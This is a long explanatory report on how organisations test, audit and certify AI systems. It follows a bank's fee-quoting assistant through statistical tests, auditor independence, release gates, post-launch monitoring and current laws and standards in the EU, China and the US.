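Scaramuzza and colleagues timed the process on a workstation, using a small credit model with about 7,800 parameters. Generating a proof took 0.74 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds. The model needs about 7 millionths of a second to produce a score without a proof, so generating the proof takes roughly 100,000 times as long. That delay is acceptable for one disputed credit decision. For an image model with 3.5 million parameters, generating a proof took 7.8 seconds.

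The model behind the bank's assistant probably has billions of parameters. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a less demanding method that splits the work between several parties and gives a statistical guarantee instead of a full proof. It took 22 seconds per token with Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. At that speed, 628 answers of 100 tokens each would take 16 days.

A valid proof covers the model that the institution hashed, but the institution could be running a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest using trusted hardware to close it. The model that the proof covers is also a converted version, whose rounding can slightly change the results.

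The proof also does not show that the test was a good one. The bank could prove that a particular assistant gave 628 particular answers even if the questions were too easy or the answer key was wrong. A zero-knowledge proof would add little for the bank, which can let an auditor read masked transcripts on its own computers. It is more useful when a developer will not let anyone see the model and the auditor needs to confirm one specific calculation.

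### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients

All these checks depend on the auditor wanting to find problems. Auditors whom the bank chooses and pays have a reason not to, because the bank may not rehire them after a harsh report. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the firms that measured their emissions.

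Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
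- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The gap between reported and actual pollution was especially large for particulates (soot and dust). Duflo and colleagues report in a later summary that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

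The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors were not the explanation. The plants also responded by cutting their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most. The state government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for false reports. Auditors often misreported anyway, which suggests that accreditation does little if nobody repeats the measurements.

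The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay improved reporting in the second year, but they caution that the results may not apply to other industries. One obstacle in AI is that repeat readings only work if two competent testers would get similar results, and AI tests often do not meet that condition yet.

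### Who should choose, pay and accredit AI auditors?

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system similar to the Gujarat reforms. A US federal body would accredit auditors, assign them to AI companies and collect fees from those companies. Joining the fee scheme would be voluntary, which would make it easier to start, but a company that expected a bad report could stay out.

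Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund with eligibility criteria for assessors, such as red-teaming experience and good internal security. Developers have been more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers room to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

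Evaluators have also written their own standard. AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises its checklist for covering whether evaluators currently work for the developer but not whether they recently did or hope to. In one assessment of Anthropic, the answer on current employment was "No", although an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

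In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members share funders and staff and have close ties to the AI industry. A central fund would not solve this if the same few donors paid into it.

Commercial audit firms want formal standards too, and they stand to gain from them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if accreditation became the norm. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. That argument is also self-interested, but the low price of audits in Gujarat supports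 it.

Cost is a common objection to stricter rules. The fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying. Desai acknowledges that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers, and wants requirements to match the risk. A few days of an auditor's time may be enough for a fee assistant, while a thorough audit of a leading AI model takes much more.

Finding people who can do the work may be harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. Most people with that expertise already work for developers, or could earn more by doing so. Strict rules on past employment would therefore exclude many of the best-qualified auditors, but loose rules would let people audit their former colleagues.

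Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would give them better access to staff and systems. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, told Krywko that this was likely to lead to "cultural capture", because auditors would come to see the staff as colleagues. Rotating the auditors might help, but it would require more of them, and few people are qualified.

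The bank can act without waiting for a national scheme. Its board could choose the auditor, rather than leaving that to the team that built the assistant, and agree a fixed fee whatever the result. It could also pay a second firm to re-mark a random 20% of the answers, as the colleges did with pollution readings. That would be 126 answers, or about four hours' work.

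## How would a compliance function use the results?

Once an auditor has confirmed that the test record is true, the bank has to act on it. The compliance department needs to know which requirement the result applies to, who may approve the assistant based on it, and how long the result stays valid once people start changing the system.

### From rule to retest

The 1% limit comes from a broader rule in the bank's own policy that customers must get accurate information about fees. The law may require the same. The table traces that rule through the March test.

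| Step | In the bank's case | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Customers must get accurate fee information | Board, advised by compliance |
| Criterion | At most 1% of fee answers wrong | Risk committee |
| Test | 628 answers to randomly drawn customer questions | Independent test team |
| Threshold | Zero to two wrong answers is a pass | Risk committee, before the run |
| Decision | Two wrong, so the assistant may launch | Risk committee, after compliance checks the record |
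| Remedy | Correct the foreign-cash fee and the missing overdraft cap | Development team |
| Retest | New questions and the same threshold for the corrected version | Independent test team |

The threshold depends on the sample size. With 1,941 answers, it would be 12 wrong answers, while the criterion would still be 1%.

An assistant with a true error rate of 0.32%, the rate observed in March, would pass the 628-answer retest only about two times in three. If the result is inconclusive, the bank could keep the March version in service, since it has passed, and warn call-centre staff about its two known faults. If customers have already received wrong fees, the remedy also includes finding them and refunding any losses.

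### Who does what

The development team builds the assistant, tests it on the tuning questions and fixes its faults. Risk and compliance staff turn the rule into a criterion, arrange the independent test and check the record. Internal auditors examine whether the whole process works. They might pick five releases from the past year and check that each had a dated plan, a test of the right version and approval from someone authorised to give it.

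The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US bank regulators issued jointly, divides the work in a similar way. Internal audit evaluates whether the bank develops and validates its models rigorously and follows its policies, but generally does not repeat that work. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get things changed. A junior tester who reports to the project manager may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing.

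Risk managers warn that the US is replacing supervisors with internal auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence (Xiao, 2026, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*). For example, if internal auditors had to validate the assistant themselves, nobody else inside the bank would be able to check the validation.

The person who sets the threshold should not be someone who needs the system to pass. If a project manager has promised an April launch and a pilot shows 1.4% of answers wrong, a limit of 2% will start to look reasonable, even to an honest manager. A compliance officer who is blamed for errors but gets no credit for a useful assistant might instead ask for 0.1%, which would need a far larger test. The risk committee should hear from both, ask the developers what is achievable, and fix the limit before anyone sees results from the official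 test.

### Choosing the tests

Wrong fees are only one of the ways the assistant could fail. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comments until 6 October, is a method for deciding which tests an organisation needs. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages, which the bank could apply as follows:

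1. *Articulate and organise.* The bank states what it needs to know, such as whether customers get the right fees and whether the assistant ever reveals account details.
2. *Define and construct.* It decides what to measure and builds a test for each question.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the tests.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate.* It works out what the results mean for the decision, including what they leave uncertain.

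The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, because AI systems and their uses vary too much. For the second stage, the bank could start from the six risks in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026): factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. Each risk needs its own kind of test, and the bank's random fee questions mainly test for factual errors. Zhou illustrates the approach with one assistant on a clinical research platform, so other organisations may need to add other risks.

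### Where US bank guidance stands

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on bank models with guidance that ties the amount of checking more closely to each model's risk. They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

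The new guidance excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the fee assistant. The accompanying notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a request for information on how banks use AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

The OCC has since filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a bulletin of 4 November that announced a framework for bank examiners. ("Super intelligence" is now the OCC's term for AI, following a recent executive order.) In the framework, the OCC suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can move customers' money may therefore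 need stricter controls than an advanced model that drafts internal memos.

The OCC's framework places no new requirements on banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It does indicate what examiners may look for, including reassessment after material changes and approval at important stages of a system's life.

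### Release gates and executable rules

A *release gate* is a checkpoint that a new version must pass before customers can use it. A compliance officer could read every test record and sign a form, but this becomes slow if developers change the assistant every week. The bank can automate part of the work by writing its rules as code. For example, the gate could block any version that lacks a test record with these properties:

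- The confidence bound is no higher than 1%.
- The record covers this exact model version, system prompt and fee schedule.
- The test is less than six months old.
- The test team has signed the record.

An inconclusive result would also block the release, because its bound is above 1%. Software can check all this in a fraction of a second, but a person has to judge whether 1% is a sensible limit and whether the test questions resembled those customers ask.

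*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) describes earlier work that turned obligations under the EU's AI Act into 43 checks. The paper's own design separates the planner, which selects the tests to rerun after a change, from the release gate. The gate does not use the planner's decisions. It determines from the current policy which tests are mandatory, and blocks the release if any of them lacks a valid record. A faulty planner can therefore cause delays or unnecessary tests, but it cannot get a version released without the required records.

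Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried nine manipulations and faults on this gate and two simpler ones. A gate that released a version whenever every scheduled test had passed stopped one of the nine. A gate that mainly checked for signed, passing records stopped three, and the full gate stopped eight. In one scenario, the model's developers signed their own passing result. Both simpler gates accepted it, but the full gate rejected it because the policy did not authorise the developers to sign. All three gates missed the ninth scenario, in which a definition that affected a fairness test had changed but nobody had listed it among the test's inputs.

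### When is old evidence still good?

Repeating every test after every change is expensive, and pointless if the change cannot affect the result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla set six conditions for reusing an earlier record:

1. Someone whom the policy authorises to sign results of this test has signed the record.
2. The rules for the test have not changed. These include its listed inputs, the maximum age of a result and who may sign.
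3. The intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
4. Every listed input is identical, which the gate checks by comparing hashes.
5. The record has not expired.
6. The result was a pass.

The version must also have been prepared under the current policy. Reusing results then leads to the same release decision as rerunning every test, provided that the listed inputs include everything that could change the outcome and that the test always gives the same result for the same inputs. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also allow tests with random results if reuse and rerunning follow the same statistical rule. The guarantee is weaker for these tests, because the results of two honestly conducted runs of the bank's 628-answer test can still fall on different sides of the threshold.

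Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied how often people leave inputs off the list in 714 public machine learning projects that use Data Version Control. This tool divides a project into steps, such as training and evaluation, and reruns a step only when one of its listed inputs changes. They replayed 38,083 saved changes and compared each step's listed inputs with the code and settings it appeared to use.

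Reuse avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of changes, the tool would have reused the result of at least one step whose code or settings had changed, and 31% of projects had at least one such case. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36. In 14 of the 40, the change had plausibly altered the output, which suggests that about 1.2% of all changes would have led to the reuse of a wrong result. Evaluation steps, whose outputs would serve as audit evidence, had the highest rate of outdated reuse.

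In January 2024, staff at the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, changed a line in the script that calculates how fairly the valuations treat different homes. The script was not on the list of inputs, so the tool would have kept the old fairness statistics. The staff added the scripts to the list that August. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found reuse of outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes before this correction and in none of the 141 after it.

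An easy remedy is to have software list the code files that each step uses. In the replay, this cut outdated reuse from 3.3% to 0.4% of changes while avoiding 81.6% of the work. Rerunning a random 10% of reused steps and fixing each missing input found was much less effective, cutting outdated reuse by at most 22%. Such spot checks are more useful for detecting when the lists are unreliable.

Many public projects are coursework or hobbies, so companies' lists of inputs may be better or worse than theirs. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun 40 affected steps, but only three reruns gave usable comparisons, and one of those three produced a different output. A list of inputs would not reveal an unannounced change by the bank's model provider, so every record also needs an expiry date.

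### Testing whether an update made a difference

Suppose the provider offers a cheaper version of the model, and the bank wants to know if the assistant would be as accurate with it. The team asks both versions the same 500 questions. The old version gets two questions wrong that the new one gets right, and the new one gets three wrong that the old one gets right. An ordinary significance test shows no significant difference, but with so few questions the new version could still be almost a percentage point worse.

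An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The bank first chooses a *margin*, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant, and concludes that the versions are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. Checking each end of the interval is a separate test with a 5% chance of error.

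If the bank chooses a margin of 0.5 percentage points, 500 questions are too few. The observed difference is 0.2 points, but the interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.9. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

questions = share of disagreements × (1.64 + 0.84)² ÷ margin²

A disagreement is a question that exactly one version gets right. If the bank expects disagreements on 1% of questions, the formula gives about 2,470 questions. Singh describes this as enough for an 80% chance of success when the versions are equally accurate, but that is the chance for each of the two tests separately. Both succeed only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance that both succeed, the formula needs 1.28 in place of 0.84, which raises the number to about 3,430.

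The team therefore asks 3,500 new questions. Both versions get 5 wrong, only the old version gets another 13 wrong, and only the new version gets another 17 wrong. The new version therefore makes four more errors, a difference of 0.11 percentage points. The standard error is √(13 + 17) ÷ 3,500, or 0.16 percentage points, and the 90% interval runs from −0.14 to +0.37. This interval lies within the margin, so the bank can call the versions equivalent in their rate of wrong fees.

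The new version still has to meet the 1% limit, because a version that is wrong 1.2% of the time could count as equivalent to one that is wrong 0.8% of the time, and a series of small declines could add up to a large one. Here the new version has 22 wrong answers in 3,500, which gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on its error rate, so it passes. If the bank is concerned only about a decline, it can drop one of the two tests, and 2,470 questions are enough.

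### Claims about compressed models

Developers often compress a model through quantisation and then describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. Singh examined 17 such claims from research papers, developers' model descriptions and software vendors' documents, and excluded one that did not meet the audit's rules. None of the other 16 stated a margin in advance. None released the question-by-question results behind the claim, so readers could not do the calculation themselves.

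Five of the 16 claims came with too little information to assess the size of the test. Of the other 11, only one was based on too few questions by Singh's formula with a margin of two percentage points, although the larger constant would raise the required number by almost 40%. A missing margin was therefore a more common problem than a small test. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 claims are too few to represent the field.

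Two models can have similar total scores even when many of their answers differ. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Typically, about 12% of questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, while the total score moved by about two points. In 145 comparisons the total did not change, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. If this happened at the bank, some customers who used to get the right fee would start getting a wrong one, while the overall error rate stayed the same.

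### Monitoring after release

After launch, the team can mark a random sample of live answers each week. A sample of 400 takes about 13 hours to mark. A *control chart* plots the number of wrong answers over time and triggers an alarm when that number is well outside the normal range. If the assistant normally gets 0.5% of answers wrong, the team expects an average of two wrong answers a week, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Teams commonly set the alarm three standard deviations above the average, so seven or more wrong answers would trigger it.

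With no change in the assistant, this chart would give a false alarm about once every four years. If the error rate rose to 2%, an alarm would come within two weeks on average. A rise to 1% would take about nine weeks to detect, because the chart uses only one week's results at a time.

A *sequential test* accumulates evidence from week to week. The bank could use imaginary bets, as in the method for stopping a test early, but bet against the claim that the error rate is 1% or less. The tester starts with £1. Each wrong answer doubles the tester's money, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the claim is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If the true rate is 2% from the start, the money reaches £20 after roughly 800 answers, or two weeks.

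After a year at 0.5%, the tester would have almost no money left, so the test could take well over another year to detect a rise to 2%. A *cumulative sum chart* solves this by keeping the balance at £1 or above. The 5% then no longer applies to the assistant's whole lifetime, so the bank has to set the alarm level according to how many false alarms it can tolerate.

Both methods track the overall error rate, so they could miss errors about a fee that few customers ask about. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may also need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm. The bank could count errors separately for each fee and look for patterns in complaints.

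### What should trigger a retest?

Zhou lists several changes that can alter an assistant's behaviour without visibly changing the application around it, including new model versions, revised prompts and updates to the documents it searches. The bank could agree in advance how to respond to these and other events.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The provider offers a new model version | Test it against the 1% limit before switching, and run an equivalence test if accuracy must not decline |
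| Developers change the system prompt, filters or lookup tool | Test the new version |
| The fee schedule changes | Update the reference answers, then run a new test |
| Customers start asking about a new account | Draw a new sample that includes those questions |
| The scoring code changes | Score the saved answers again |
| Monitoring raises an alarm | Investigate, suspend the assistant if customers are at risk, and retest after any repair |
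| The record expires | Run a new test, even if there has been no known change |

The scoring code is easy to overlook. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from a model's text, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

A new 628-answer test takes about 21 hours to mark, or twice that if two people mark every answer. Developers who adjust the prompt every week could avoid most of this work by releasing their changes together once a month, except for urgent corrections.

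### Benefits and objections

Supporters expect decisions to be more comparable because every version faces the same rule. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate supports this, as it stopped far more manipulations than the simpler gates, but they wrote the scenarios themselves. The case for earlier detection rests mostly on calculations like those for the control chart, which assume random samples and correct marking. The Federal Reserve's case for clear responsibility draws on supervisory experience rather than measured results. The pollution audits in Gujarat provide stronger evidence, but for the narrower point that auditors report more truthfully when they do not depend on those they check.

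One objection is that testing becomes paperwork. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Marks would ask what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what it left untested. At the bank, the answer to the last question would include the six fees that never appeared in the test. US regulators seem to share some of this concern. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation. The standards may reduce pointless paperwork, but they could also weaken the incentive to keep good records.

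Another objection is that organisations will choose thresholds they can pass. NIST's draft warns of a related problem, Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Even a researcher with no product to sell can change a result by choosing a different threshold. Singh first found that one of 12 claims rested on too few questions. A different reading of the audit's rules on margins raised the number to five. Singh later withdrew that reading, and after further corrections the count was one of 11. Readers can follow these changes because Singh published dated amendments. The bank should log changes to its thresholds in the same way.

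Cost is a more serious problem for small firms. The number of answers a test needs depends on the limit and the desired certainty, so a bank with 5,000 customers has to mark as many answers as a bank with five million. The revised federal guidance generally leaves out banks with $30 billion or less in assets, but their customers lose just as much from a wrong fee. Small banks may still face questions about AI from state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the regulators' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

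Several small banks could share the cost of testing a common model, but each would still have to test its own prompts and fee schedule. A cheaper option is to have the language model identify which fee the customer is asking about, and have a conventional program supply the amount and any cap in fixed wording. The bank could then check every fee in the program directly, and would need a statistical test only for how often the model picks the wrong fee.

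## What do laws and certification schemes require, and how have they worked?

So far the bank has chosen its own limit, test and auditor. Laws and certification schemes restrict some of these choices. Some require a documented process, such as a written policy for testing new models. Others require a measured result, such as the shares of men and women that a hiring tool recommends, but don't set a level it must reach. A few set a numerical pass mark, like the bank's limit of 1% wrong answers. In the table, only the Chinese standard sets one.

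| Rule | What it asks for | What an outsider checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documented process and measured results | Often nothing before release; for some systems, the documents and tests | Law; main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Measured results of a stated quality | The model itself, in many cases | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
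| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Documented process and pass marks | The system's outputs and the provider's documents | Recommended standard, in effect since November 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Documented process | Whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework | Law from January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Documented process, for auditors | The auditors' competence and independence | Signed; criteria due by January 2028, registry by January 2029 |
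| White House accord | Documented process | Whether a company's controls work | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Measured result | How often a hiring tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity | Law; the city has enforced it since July 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documented process | The organisation's management system | Voluntary; published in December 2023 |

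### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest testing duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or that lenders use to judge whether people can repay a loan. The bank's fee assistant is not classed as high-risk. In the EU, the bank would have to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, but the Act would not require it to test whether the fees the assistant quotes are right.

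If the bank built a system to score loan applicants, the Act would require the bank to test it before use against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This resembles the bank's approach to fees, but the Act lets the provider (the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name) choose the metric, threshold and sample size.

The Act is more specific about records. The provider's technical documentation must describe the test data and metrics, and include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is. The bank's test record would meet much of this, and also includes details the Act does not mention, such as a confidence bound and a list of discarded runs.

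Before release, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring and most other stand-alone high-risk uses, the provider does this itself (a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC vocabulary), by checking its quality management system and documentation and then signing a declaration.

Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant official standards. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that already exists for the product. A substantial modification to any high-risk system triggers a new assessment.

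None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days before the deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the law firm, the delay gives businesses time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished.

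Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these *harmonised standards*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

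The first such standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers quality management systems, which concern how a company organises its work rather than how often its AI is right. Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, counts 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 in development. None of the five published standards it lists as major is about measuring accuracy.

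Private bodies write these standards, but a cited standard has legal force, so outsiders have an interest in how the standards are written. In November the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

### Tests of general-purpose models

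The developer of the language model behind the bank's assistant may have separate duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted.

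The Code asks for three qualities in these evaluations:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. Signs of it include a large enough sample, a calculation of statistical power, and keeping test data out of training.
- *External validity* means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
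- *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The third definition is narrower than the one in measurement science, because an outside laboratory that reran a test with the developer's code would repeat any fault in that code.

Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter also commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The evaluations cover large-scale dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. The Code gives more guidance than the Act on how to run a good test, but it leaves each developer to decide what level of risk is acceptable and to explain its reasons.

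### China's pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025 applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, especially services that could influence public opinion. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out its requirements. It contains a long list of documents to check, as well as these numerical tests:

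| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Safety of answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
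| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The two refusal tests work together, because a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second.

The safety questions come from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy. Most people rarely ask about such things, so a 10% failure rate on these questions does not mean that one in ten everyday answers is unsafe.

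The pass mark applies to the observed rate and makes no allowance for chance. If people judge 1,000 answers, a service with 100 unacceptable ones still passes. The exact 95% upper bound for that result is about 11.7%, so it would not show that the service meets a 10% limit under the fee assistant's decision rule, which would allow at most 84 unacceptable answers. A service with a true failure rate of exactly 10% would pass the human check slightly more than half the time, and one at 11% would pass about one time in six. The standard also has no inconclusive result, so every service is rated either compliant or non-compliant.

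Each provider writes its own questions and has to update them at least once a month. Frequent updates make it harder for a model to memorise the test, but because the questions differ between providers, scores of 95% from one and 92% from another do not show which service is safer. The standard also suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Unless the provider keeps separate questions for the official test, this is tuning on test data, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns against.

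The pass marks come from a recommended national standard, not a mandatory one, according to a standards seller's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025). The 90% mark for safe answers is in the standard's main text, but the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". Providers still have a reason to follow the standard, because its stated purposes include supporting the registration of AI services with the authorities. CSET considers it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

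For financial information services, the listed risks include content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". It is unclear whether a wrong overdraft fee would qualify, so even under this detailed standard the bank would have to decide for itself what counts as a wrong answer.

### Audits of a developer's own rules

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. SB 315 covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. These developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, they must also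 hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

The framework has to describe the thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities are dangerous, but the developer sets them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to delay release if the score is above 60%. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test and respected the limit. The developer could follow its framework in full even if the test was too weak to reveal a dangerous ability.

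A good auditor might still notice a weak test. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) requires auditors to have access to technical expertise in the safety of these models and to assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It also gives them access to all materials reasonably necessary, although the developer can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists this as one of four amendments that the Senate adopted on 21 May.

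As a customer of such a developer, the bank could read the redacted audit report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving it. The bank could learn from the report whether its supplier had substantially complied with the law, but the report would not contain an error rate for questions about fees.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, so their assessments could include tests of the system itself. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any AI company to hire a designated organization. Companies may still have a reason to do so, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm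 can consider an audit, although the audit does not settle the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered people will be banned from January 2029 only from auditing the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the ban more broadly, as stopping unregistered people from conducting an AI audit. A consultant hired to test the bank's assistant against the bank's own 1% limit would probably not have to register if no state law required the controls involved.

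AB 1405 also sets audit reporting rules that would be useful for any test record. The report must list anything in scope that the auditor did not assess, along with important gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. It calls for four layers of oversight for each company: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

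Checking whether a control works is closer to a test than checking whether a company followed its own framework. For example, an auditor could plant 100 examples of forbidden behaviour in a model's logs and count how many the monitoring system caught. Interviewing the monitoring team and reading its procedures could also pass as an assessment of the controls, and would be much cheaper, but it would provide much weaker evidence.

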